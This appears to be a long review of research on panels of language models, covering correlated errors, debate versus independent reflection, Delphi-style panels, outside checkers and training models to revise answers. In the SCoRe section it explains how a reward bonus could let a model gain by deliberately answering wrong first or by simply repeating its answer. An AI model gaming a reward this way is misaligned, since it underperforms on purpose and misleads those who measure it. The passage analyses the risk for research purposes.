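For three voters this is 3 / (1 + 2c). The correlation, c, is 0 if one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely, and 1 if the voters are always right or wrong together. The middle column assumes each voter is wrong on 20% of questions.

| Correlation | Chance that a second voter is wrong when the first is | Effective voters among three |
|---|---|---|
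| 0 | 20% | 3.0 |
| 0.25 | 40% | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 92% | 1.07 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 |

Adding voters helps less and less, because the effective number of independent voters cannot exceed 1 / c, where c is the correlation between voters. At a correlation of 0.25, a thousand voters are equivalent to fewer than four independent ones.

Language models fall well short of independence even when they have never communicated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine counted for 2.18 voters. Their agreement still meant something. When all nine agreed they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one dissented. But nine independent voters of the same quality would almost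 never have been unanimously wrong. (The right answer here was the majority view of 100 people, who were often divided themselves, so some of the errors are debatable.)

Accurate models can still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth only 1.41 independent voters. The researchers warn against using this number to predict accuracy. A mixed panel of eleven stronger and weaker models was worth 3.83 independent voters, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models.

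### Debate against reflection

Batra and colleagues measured how much more independence copies of a model lose when they communicate. They wrote or collected 2,400 questions, split equally among knowledge and reasoning, moral and political judgement, and safety, such as whether to comply with a risky request. Of these, 1,700 had a reference answer. Three copies of a model answered each question, then either debated it for three rounds or spent three rounds reflecting without seeing one another's answers. The researchers tested three small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

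Debate raised accuracy over the initial vote by 1.2 points for Qwen and Gemma, and by 0.5 points for Llama, which could be chance. It raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by more. Compared with reflection, that rate was 3.1 points higher for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama. After debate, Qwen's groups were wrong on 10.8% of the questions and unanimously wrong on 9.8%, so disagreement within the group could signal only about one error in eleven.

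These figures exclude questions with an unreadable answer. Including those questions would have made debate appear to gain three points, because most of the unreadable answers came in the first round and counted against the vote.

Most of the new agreement was on the answer the majority already held. When a group began split two to one and ended unanimous, it settled on the majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the model. This happened about as often in groups that ended up wrong as in those that ended up right, except with Llama, where it was more common in the wrong ones. When the initial majority was wrong, all three copies agreed on its answer after debate 76% of the time, for both Qwen and Llama. After reflection, they did so 54% of the time for Qwen and 43% for Llama.

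Batra and colleagues continued for twelve rounds on 600 of the questions. The table gives the range across the three models for questions on which the copies initially disagreed.

| Effective voters among three | Debate | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| After three rounds | 1.15 to 1.33 | 1.80 to 2.34 |
| After twelve rounds | 1.02 to 1.07 | 1.70 to 2.10 |

By the twelfth round, between 94% and 99% of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the reflecting groups. Qwen's debating groups were unanimously wrong on 40% of these disputed questions and its reflecting groups on 21%, but both figures are rough because there were only about 45 groups.

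Looking only at disputed questions makes the copies seem more independent than they usually are. Across all questions with a reference answer, three debating copies counted as 1.07 independent voters after three rounds, but three reflecting copies counted as only 1.27 to 1.62. The copies therefore lacked most of their independence even without debate.

A low number of effective voters isn't necessarily a fault. If three experts share everything they know and all reach the best available conclusion, they will always be right or wrong together and so count as one voter, but their answer may be better than any vote among them. In that case accuracy should rise noticeably, but here it rose by only about a point. So when three debating copies agree, their answer is best treated as one opinion, about as reliable as their initial vote. Dalkey saw a milder version of this in his student groups, whose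 error grew relative to the spread of their answers after feedback.

### When a model's answer changes

A model that changes its answer in a debate usually writes out its reasoning first. Batra and colleagues tested whether this reasoning shows that the model has checked the question again. They took responses in which a copy of the model had changed its answer, removed everything it had written, and made it answer immediately after reading the message for that round. If this immediate answer matched the changed answer, the change was settled before the model wrote anything.

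| Changes settled before any written reasoning (%) | Debate | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65.4 | 22.3 |
| Llama | 52.4 | 35.4 |
| Gemma | 48.5 | 12.6 |

In roughly half to two thirds of the answer changes during debate, the model did not need its own written reasoning to reach the new answer. As a control, the researchers inserted reasoning that Qwen had written about an unrelated question. The gap between debate and reflection shrank from 43 points to 5, mainly because the figure for reflection more than doubled. This makes the result harder to interpret, since such an increase is unexpected if the test measures only how settled an answer is.

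An early change may also come from persuasion rather than copying, because the model had read its peers' arguments by then. To separate the two influences, the researchers showed Qwen either the peers' final answers or their reasoning with the final line removed. They measured the ratio of the probability of the peer's answer to that of Qwen's own previous answer. Showing the answers alone multiplied this ratio by 1.8, and showing the reasoning multiplied it by 3.7. Reasoning often reveals the answer even without its final line, so some of its effect may still be copying. A persuasive argument can also be wrong, as Hao and colleagues found when they gave models plausible but flawed reasoning.

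The description of the source also mattered. In another test, the prompt introduced a disagreeing peer as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. Changing the record from poor to strong multiplied the same ratio by 1.8 for Qwen, 2.4 for Llama and 6.7 for Gemma. Changing the title from member of the public to professor multiplied it by 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2, respectively. A professor with a poor record persuaded all three models less than a peer with no description. Giving more weight to a record than to a title is sensible, but these records were only claims in the prompt, and a false one would presumably have worked as well.

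In the last test, Batra and colleagues swapped only the labels on two responses, so that a peer's text appeared as the model's own earlier answer and the model's text appeared as the peer's. The swap left the evidence in each text unchanged, but it multiplied the ratio in favour of the relabelled text by 2.1 for Qwen, 3.0 for Llama and 3.7 for Gemma, while moving a text to another place in the prompt made almost no difference. Kumaran and colleagues had found the same bias in another Gemma model.

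### Other models and other debates

All three models are small, at roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, and they followed one protocol in which every copy read what all the others wrote. *The Cost of Consensus* used teams of ten copies and found a similar pattern in two of its three models, which were also small. When Qwen2.5-7B debated hard academic questions, an average of 90.1% of the copies ended on the most common answer, compared with 81.7% when they revised alone. The team's accuracy was lower after debate, at 60.7% against 66.7%.

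The third model, Ministral-3-8B, is an exception. On arithmetic problems with unusually large numbers, debate reduced agreement from 55.2% to 42.3%, and accuracy fell from 48.3% to 20.7%. Reading nine other solutions seems to have led the model into errors, and it lost 70% of its right answers from one round to the next.

Newer models may be less likely to change their answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models debate 50 questions about political and social issues. Some groups used only models from the GPT-5.6 family, and others combined one of these with two open-weight models. In every set-up, the models ended with the option they had started with in 92% to 97% of comparisons, even when instructed to be hostile. But the questions had no right answers, and models that agree from the start have no reason to change. The result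 therefore doesn't show how much independence the strongest models lose when they debate questions of fact.

### Disagreement as a resource for checking

Someone who cannot check every answer can start with the ones on which the panel disagrees. In Shu's code-judging experiment, seven different models debated, and by the third round every wrong verdict was unanimous, so disagreement could no longer help find errors.

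Shu also tested an outside check by replacing one of the seven models' votes with that of a verifier, which ran each program on a fifth of its tests. Replacing one vote can change the majority only when the panel is split four to three. There were ten such splits before the debate, two after one round and none after that. The verifier replaced each model in turn on each of the 291 programs with readable verdicts throughout, for a total of 2,037 substitutions. Before the debate, eight substitutions changed the panel's verdict, and all eight were corrections. No substitution changed the verdict after one, two or three rounds.

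The eight corrections came from only two programs, so this verifier could make little difference. It might have made more difference on the 309 excluded programs, where close splits were more common. One model caused most of the unreadable verdicts, and removing it from the panel left the pattern unchanged.

Debate is not the only way to lose the disagreement. On a matched set of 280 programs, Shu varied what the models saw before they gave their second verdict:

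| What the models saw | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| First verdicts, before any revision | 43% |
| Random verdicts from invented colleagues | 78% |
| A request to look again, with no colleagues | 84% |
| Colleagues' real verdicts | 90% |
| Colleagues' real verdicts and reasons | 94% |

Models changed between 10% and 12% of their verdicts in each condition. The colleagues mainly affected the direction of those changes. When the colleagues' verdicts were random, 89.5% of the changes went towards the majority shown. Some of those changes would have gone that way anyway, because the invented colleagues mostly voted "correct" and most of the programs were correct.

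A verifier that can overrule the whole panel can change a verdict even when the vote isn't close, but it still has to be used on the right cases. Shu recommends running it before the panel reconsiders any verdicts, while the votes still show which ones are doubtful.

### When to act on an agreed answer

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) kept the debate and added a rule for deciding when to trust its result. Three different models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) debated multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro over four rounds, counting their initial answers as the first. Each model stated a probability for every option, and the researchers averaged the three models' probabilities for each option.

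The rule uses conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose the panel first answers 99 questions with known answers, and the organisers record the average probability the models gave to the right option on each. They use the fifth-lowest of these probabilities as a threshold. On a new question, they keep every option whose average probability reaches the threshold. If the new question is of the same kind as the other 99, the probability given to its right option is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. It therefore falls below the threshold at most 5% of the time, so the set contains the right answer at least 95% of the time, even if the models judge their own confidence badly.

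If the set has one option, the system acts on it. If it has several, a person chooses among them, and if it is empty, a person reviews the whole question. Suppose the panel assigns a probability of 85% to 6 billion and 12% to 5 billion. With a threshold of 10%, both stay in the set and the question goes to a person, even if all three models rate 6 billion most likely.

The thresholds show how often the panel was confidently wrong. The final threshold was 26% in mathematics but 0.5% in engineering, because the panel had given almost no probability to the right answer on too many engineering calibration questions.

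The models ended up unanimous on 4,020 of the 4,158 test questions, and 586 of those agreements, or about 15%, were wrong. The rule flagged 81.9% of the wrong agreements by returning more than one option, but it also flagged 31.9% of the right ones. At these rates, acting only on the unflagged agreements would reduce the error rate from 15% to about 4% and would leave a person to review some 1,600 flagged answers, about 70% of which were already right. The results varied greatly by subject. The rule flagged nearly every agreement in law, right or wrong, but only 11% of the wrong agreements in mathematics.

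The 95% guarantee applies to the sets over all questions, not to the answers that the system acts on. It holds only for a round chosen in advance, so it would not cover a system that stopped as soon as one option remained. It could also fail if the new questions differed from the calibration questions. Wang and colleagues found that a much simpler rule did about as well. It flagged every question on which the highest average probability was below 95%, which included 79.4% of the wrong agreements and 26.8% of the right ones. Unlike this rule, conformal prediction provides the guarantee and gives the reviewer a list of plausible answers.

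Their counts can be used to test an even simpler rule, which flags every question on which the models disagreed in the first round. It would have caught 80% of the wrong agreements, almost as many as the conformal rule, but it would also have flagged roughly 40% of the right ones. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and 469 of these ended in a wrong agreement, compared with 117 of the 2,195 on which they initially agreed. Agreements reached through debate were therefore wrong at least 24% of the time, while those that existed before the debate were wrong about 5% of the time. The disputed questions were presumably harder, so debate need not have caused this difference, but the final answers alone do not reveal it.

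## Do the safeguards of the Delphi method work for panels of language models?

In most of the debates described so far, every model read what all the others had written. The Delphi method avoids this open exchange, so language models on a panel that follows its rules might stay more independent of one another. Several research groups have built such panels.

### Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, wanted estimates for risk models, such as the chance that attackers with access to a language model succeed in developing malware. Nobody can observe such quantities directly, so analysts usually ask a panel of human experts, which typically takes three to four months.

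The panel consists of five instances of one model, each given a persona such as a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst or a compliance officer. Each panellist reads the evidence and gives an estimate with written reasons, without seeing the other answers. Another instance acts as mediator and summarises the estimates, the main arguments for higher and lower values, and the points of disagreement, without attributing any view to a panellist. The panellists read this summary and keep or revise their estimates. The panel's answer is usually the mean or median of the final estimates.

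To test accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz used three cybersecurity benchmarks with published success rates for various AI agents. They hid one rate at a time and had the panel estimate it from the others. Panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the mean of the other rates was off by 12 to 20 points. But the panellists answered only once in these tests, so the results show that the models made good first estimates, not whether the mediator or a second round would improve them.

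Lorenz and Fritz did use two rounds when they repeated three studies of human experts, but those questions had no known answers. In one study, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel by 5 points on average, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. On the ice sheets' contribution to sea level by 2050 under strong warming, both model panels gave about half the human median. These comparisons measure agreement with experts, who may be wrong. *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025) also measures agreement with experts, and reports that Google's Gemini reproduced 95% of published expert conclusions on topics such as insomnia and back pain.

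In one case, the second round clearly did harm. A worksheet on ransomware listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 by those who do. The wording was ambiguous, but the human experts estimated the amount paid, as intended. Four of the five Claude panellists instead multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000, while the fifth answered $575,000. The mediator reported a mean of $254,000 and noted that one expert was much higher. The fifth panellist then cut its estimate to $275,000 because it was an outlier. If the other four kept their estimates, this change lowered the panel's mean to $194,000, further from the intended figure.

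GPT-5.1's panel split the same way, but its lone dissenter kept its estimate and suggested that the others had factored in the chance of payment. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every panellist in both panels gave a first estimate within 6% of $550,000.

### Two panels from February 2025

Bertolotti and Mari (2025), in *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as both the organiser and all the experts. They gave each expert a randomly chosen nationality, education and field, and asked five rounds of questions about the future of generative AI. They ran the study 12 times, with 5 or 15 experts, and recorded which themes came up. Geopolitics and international collaboration appeared in all 12 runs, and sustainability in three.

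This shows how repeatable the output was, but Bertolotti and Mari did not measure consensus or accuracy. They also wondered whether the same themes always came first because of the opening questions or because of the model itself.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) used language models to estimate the probabilities of possible flaws in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They ran 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini in 40 expert roles for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 points. The final average gave more weight to experts whose estimates had changed least. Dalkey's results on holdouts, the people who kept to their estimates, would support this weighting for human panels, but a steady estimate may be weak evidence of accuracy when the experts are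 copies of one model.

Barrett and colleagues first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were known. Its probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's users, meaning they were closer to how often events happened. Calibration is only one part of accuracy. If 30% of the events happen, a panel that answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. The safety case itself had no outcomes to check, so the researchers ran the panel ten times and found that its answers varied little.

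| Panel | Checked against known answers | Checked only for agreement or repeatability |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz and Fritz | First-round estimates of benchmark results | Two-round estimates, against human experts |
| Barrett and colleagues | Calibration of final forecasts | Safety-case estimates, over ten runs |
| Bertolotti and Mari | Nothing | Themes, over 12 runs |

None of the three reported whether accuracy rose from one round to the next. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) came closer to answering that, although its procedure had no mediator. Three models forecast 202 events, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. The table shows the log loss of the group's median forecast. Log loss is higher when a forecast gives the actual outcome a lower probability.

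| Group and information | First forecast | Second forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 |

Only the change in the first row was statistically significant, and with four comparisons even that could be luck. The gain was also small, equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. There was no reflection control, but the copies also had a second look at the question and did not improve, so a second look alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

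### Anonymity

Dalkey intended anonymity to weaken the influence of dominant individuals. Bertolotti and Mari considered the bandwagon effect negligible in their panel because no model has a stronger personality than another. But the debate experiments show that models follow majorities even when no model dominates. Giving a panellist status in the prompt can add to this effect, though in tests by Batra and colleagues a professor's title had a clear effect on only one of three models. Among copies of one model, a panellist has no status unless the organisers describe its persona to the others.

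Models do respond to another kind of identity, whether a text is their own. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had copies of a model each read one other copy's answer. When two copies disagree, both compare the same two texts, so if only the content mattered, they should on average adopt the other's answer as often as they keep their own.

The researchers express this with counts like those in their martingale argument. Suppose an instance has a count of 5 for each of two answers. If it adds 1 for its own previous answer and 3 for its peer's, it will give the peer's answer next with probability 8/14, or 57%. If it adds 1 for each, the probability is 50%.

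When the texts were labelled, Qwen2.5-32B adopted its peer's answer in 80% of disagreements on medical questions and kept its own in 19%. Without labels, it adopted the peer's answer in 51% and kept its own in 49%. Removing the labels made it 64% less likely to give up a right answer for a peer's wrong one, but only 15% less likely to accept a correction. Labels made models favour the peer's answer more in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and test.

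Batra and Kumaran found the opposite bias, towards text labelled as the model's own. Prompt wording may explain some of the difference. The labelled prompt used by Choi and colleagues asked for an update based on "other agents' opinions", which points the model towards its peer, while the unlabelled one listed two opinions. Removing the labels goes further than Delphi's anonymity, since human panellists always know which estimate is theirs.

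Hiding identities also doesn't remove the pressure to agree with the majority. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looked inside a small Qwen model for traces of the fact its original answer depended on. In 49 instances that gave in to their peers in every round, the researchers could still detect that fact 86% of the time in the first round and 54% in the third. These instances resemble Asch's participants who went along with an answer they knew was wrong, although a trace of the fact doesn't show that the model still favoured its original answer.

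### Controlled feedback

Delphi organisers summarise panellists' responses before passing them on, to filter out talk that serves personal or group interests. Model panellists have no careers or rivalries, so there may be less to filter out, and a summary can lose useful information.

In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google estimated the number of disks in a jar from photographs. They then discussed their estimates in chat messages of about seven words and tried to agree. The average of a group's first estimates was typically off by a factor of about 2.8, and the agreed estimate by a factor of about 2.5. Models that saw only one another's numbers improved too, but by less.

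This result favours discussion over seeing only a statistic, as did the experiment by Gürçay and colleagues with students. But the chat lasted up to ten rounds, while the models that saw only numbers revised once, so some of the advantage may come from the extra computation.

A mediator can summarise panellists' arguments as well as their numbers, but only the arguments they submit. In the ransomware case, the Claude panellists' multiplication appeared only in their private reasoning, not in the reasons they submitted. The mediator therefore could not report the assumption that divided the panel, and the panellist with the intended reading learned little more than that it was an outlier.

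### Statistical aggregation

The Delphi method uses the median as the panel's answer so that members don't have to agree, but the outlier in the Claude panel still moved towards the others. Combining answers is also less useful when panellists make the same errors.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. Across 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would probably also exceed the random rate. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A panel of more accurate models may therefore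 have less of the variety that makes voting useful.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example of majority voting discarding correct answers. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%, although identifying it requires questions with known answers.

### Varied membership

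Organisers of human panels look for experts with different knowledge, so that one member can notice what another has missed. A persona changes a model's instructions but leaves its knowledge the same. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced their five security-expert personas with five identical "superforecasters", the panels' estimates moved by only 2 to 3 points on average.

In the first round of the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points per question, and the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After one round of the mediator's feedback, most of the variety that the personas had added was gone. The difference between personas had fallen to 0.5 points, while the difference between models was still 4.4.

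When one model plays several roles, its errors also remain correlated. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), one model played a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert, and the correlations between the roles' errors ranged from 0.52 to 0.86. By Kish's formula, the average correlation of about 0.67 makes the three roles equivalent to about 1.3 independent voters. The sceptic added some variety on two of the four datasets, but the other two roles were largely redundant on all four.

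Personas can sometimes be useful. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026), where models judged how similar stories were, one group of personas had less correlated errors than another (0.39 against 0.46) and produced better majority votes, even though its members were generally less accurate. *More Is Not More* (2026) found that personas considerably widened the range of models' opinions, and that adding personas helped more than describing each in greater detail. A wider range of opinions is valuable when the aim is to collect viewpoints, but it doesn't show that the panel has more knowledge.

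Mixing different models has better support. The forecasting groups improved only when their members were different models, and in the study by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, copies of one model gained nothing from discussion. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had panels of models judge which side of a debate was right. In panels of copies, a lone member who was right gave way more often than a lone member who was wrong, while in mixed panels the reverse was true. These results do not show that revision beats extra votes from the same mixture of models, and revision did not beat them in the multiple-choice tests by Ferreira and colleagues.

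### How readily people and models change their answers

Delphi's safeguards control what panellists learn about one another, so they cannot help if panellists change their answers merely because someone asks again. In the 2023 experiment by Bolger and colleagues, people who read mostly opposing answers changed only about one in ten of their own. GPT-4o changed 37% of its disputed answers without seeing anyone else's.

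These figures exaggerate the difference. The people made yes-or-no forecasts, while GPT-4o answered academic questions with up to ten options. GPT-4o's figure also covers only questions on which its copies had already disagreed. If it had kept all its answers to the other questions, its overall rate would have been about 8%. People also change their minds without feedback, as Dalkey's students did when they answered again a day later, although they gave numerical estimates, which can shift slightly, unlike a yes-or-no answer.

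The ransomware study allows a closer comparison because nine human experts and the model panels answered the same questions over two rounds. A measure of the spread within each panel fell by a quarter for the people (from 0.73 to 0.55), by about three fifths for Claude (from 0.49 to 0.19) and by a fifth for GPT-5.1 (from 0.10 to 0.08), whose panel had little disagreement to begin with. The models mentioned the panel's average or feedback in about half of their written reasons, while the people did so in fewer than 1%.

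Carro and colleagues compared how people and models responded to debates between two AI systems on unfamiliar scientific topics. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. People had far more wrong answers to correct, partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. They also judged two opposing advocates, whereas a Delphi panellist reads a summary of what other panellists think.

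## What makes revision rounds more accurate in practice?

The Delphi safeguards help little when the whole panel shares a mistake. External feedback can still help, because a program that fails a sound test is wrong no matter how many panellists approve of it.

### Outside checks

A check helps partly by limiting which answers a model revises. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right. When it revises, it corrects 40% of its wrong answers and changes 20% of its right ones to wrong ones. If it revises every answer, it corrects 80 and gets 160 newly wrong, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 72%.

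Now suppose it revises only the answers that a checker rejects. The checker misses 10% of the wrong answers and raises a false alarm on 5% of the right ones. It rejects 180 wrong answers, of which the model corrects 72, and 40 right answers, of which the model spoils 8. Accuracy rises to 86.4%. In general,

new recovery rate = old recovery rate × (1 − miss rate)

new harm rate = old harm rate × false alarm rate

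| Checker | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Corrected | Spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (revise everything) | – | – | 80 | 160 | 72.0% |
| Reliable | 10% | 5% | 72 | 8 | 86.4% |
| Misses half the errors | 50% | 5% | 40 | 8 | 83.2% |
| Rejects too much | 10% | 50% | 72 | 80 | 79.2% |

A missed error leaves a wrong answer as it was, so even the third checker raises accuracy, but a false alarm puts a right answer at risk. False alarms matter more for strong models, because at 95% accuracy the reliable checker would reject about 48 right answers and only 45 wrong ones. A model that trusts the checker may also give up rejected answers more readily than the example assumes. Even if the model spoiled all 40 right answers that the reliable checker rejected in the example, accuracy would still reach 83.2%.

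In 2023, Huang and colleagues checked answers against an answer key, which neither missed errors nor flagged correct answers, and revision then raised accuracy on every test instead of lowering it. Checkers available in practice are less reliable. A sound program test seldom rejects a correct program, but it misses any bug that it doesn't trigger. A calculator catches an arithmetic error but not a misreading of the problem. Retrieval can supply a fact that the model lacks, though an outdated document may only confirm an outdated answer.

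Finding an error also doesn't mean a model can repair it. Olausson and colleagues found in 2023 that even strong models failed to repair their programs when they saw test cases but not the desired results, as Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) note in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. Useful feedback therefore often has to show what went wrong, and somebody has to write the tests or pay for the searches. A forecast can't be tested until the event has happened.

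### Training a model to revise

Developers can also use known answers during training, so that the model can later revise without a checker. Kumar and colleagues tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on competition mathematics. They first trained the model to imitate examples of good revisions, then developed SCoRe, a method based on reinforcement learning.

| Training | First attempt (%) | Second attempt (%) | Corrected (% of all problems) | Spoiled (% of all problems) |
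|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Imitating its own successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| The same, plus examples of keeping right answers | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Imitating wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus examples of keeping right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

In the second row, every training example replaced a wrong answer with a right one, so the model had no examples of answers it should leave alone. Adding such examples reduced the harm, but the model in the fifth row, which never spoiled a right answer, also never fixed a wrong one.

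Another weakness of imitation was that the examples contained the original model's mistakes, while the trained model made different ones. During training, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones.

Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model trains on its own current answers. But the model can also earn a high reward by giving its best answer first and then repeating it. SCoRe uses two stages of training to discourage this. The first stage rewards the model for a correct second attempt and penalises it for first attempts that stray from those of the original model, so it has to improve its revisions to earn more reward.

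In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus for improvement:

bonus = α × (score of second attempt − score of first attempt)

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and α is 2. A second attempt that corrects an error earns 3 points, one that keeps a right answer earns 1, and one that changes a right answer to a wrong one loses 2. A model would therefore earn more by getting the first attempt wrong on purpose (0 + 3) than by being right twice (1 + 1). The mathematics results show no sign of this, since first attempts were right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus.

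The table's last two columns give shares of all problems. Converting them to the usual rates shows that SCoRe raised the recovery rate from about 10% to 14.5% and cut the harm rate from 30% to 2.3%, so the model mostly learned to leave right answers alone. Both stages mattered, as the gain from revising fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus.

SCoRe also did well compared with voting among separate solutions, which few revision methods have done. With 32 solutions per problem, that kind of vote raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while a vote among 16 solutions, each revised once, raised it by 10.5 points.

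The method needs many training questions with checkable answers, and Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of revision. Models trained later have not always kept their skill on other tasks. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan and colleagues tested S²R, a 2025 method that uses reinforcement learning to teach self-checking. Its accuracy at sorting words fell from 16.3% to 3.8% after one revision and to zero after five. On the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24, it fell from 20.4% to 6.1% over five rounds.

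### Revision within a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write out long reasoning before they answer. They often reach an answer partway through and then recheck it, so they revise without a separate request.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied how eight reasoning models revised their answers on five mathematics tests. They treated the text between one possible answer and the next as a reflection. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Even so, the final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first ones. That is a better result than most requests to revise have produced, but the reflections used 17% to 48% of the tokens.

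Training seems to have improved first answers far more than revisions. Kang and colleagues compared two open models before and after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of their first answers rose by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the contribution of later reflections rose by only 0.3 and 0.1. In another experiment, they varied the share of training solutions containing a successful correction from 0% to 100%. The trained models became no better at correcting errors, which agrees with Kumar and colleagues' findings on imitation.

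More reasoning can also lower accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested models on simple counting questions with irrelevant mathematical statements added. The models were told they had, say, an apple and an orange, and were asked how many fruits they had. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% when it was prompted to reason for longer. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable under the same instruction, and longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on ordinary arithmetic tests.

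Results from DeepSeek-R1 show why length alone is hard to interpret. Gema and colleagues ranked five of its responses to each question by length. With five distracting statements, the shortest responses were right about 70% of the time and the longest about 30%. But asking R1 to reason for longer had no such effect, so confusion may have made its responses longer, rather than the reverse. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) also describes accuracy rising with length at first, then becoming unstable and falling. *Know When to Stop* (2026) compared similarly long solutions to competition problems and found more recalculation and self-contradiction in the wrong ones. These, too, could be effects of a model's difficulty with a problem as well as causes of its errors.

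A model's written reasoning sometimes shows how a harmful flip happens. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) uses the term "harmful overthinking" for reasoning that reaches the right answer and then loses it. In a counting problem from *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), a version of R1 correctly answered 220 with a limit of 4,000 tokens. With 8,000, it rechecked its work, raised the possibility that it had counted some cases twice, and changed its answer to 198. The researchers read 80 harmful flips, and 54 involved this kind of explicit second-guessing. They sampled only harmful flips, so the figure doesn't show how often second-guessing helps.

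Thinking for longer is least useful when the model lacks a fact. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini on factual questions barely changed when it used over eight times as many reasoning tokens. Gemini 2.5 improved by more than 6% on one test, but largely because the smallest reasoning limit had cut it off early. Retrieval is a more promising way to supply the missing fact.

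### Varied answers and stated confidence in debate

In Choi and colleagues' model of debate, discussion brings no gain on average because every answer counts equally. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* tests two changes to debates among five copies of a small model.

The first change is to start from more varied answers. Researchers collect ten answers and pick five, including as many different answers as possible. The share of questions with at least one right starting answer rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. But this selection discards information about how common each answer was. If seven of ten answers put the world population in 2000 at 6 billion and the others say 4, 5 and 7, the debate starts with 6, 6, 4, 5 and 7, so the right answer's share drops from 70% to 40%.

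The second change is to have each copy state its confidence from 0 to 10. Since models tend to overstate their confidence, the researchers trained them with a reward based on the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. If a model is right 60% of the time but always states 90%, its average reward is 0.6 × ln 0.9 + 0.4 × ln 0.1, or about −0.98. If it states 60%, the average rises to about −0.67, so it gets a higher reward for stating its actual accuracy. The training also rewarded right answers given after reading the other copies' answers, to teach the models how much weight to give a confident answer from another copy.

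These are the average accuracies over six tests, four of which also supplied training questions:

| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
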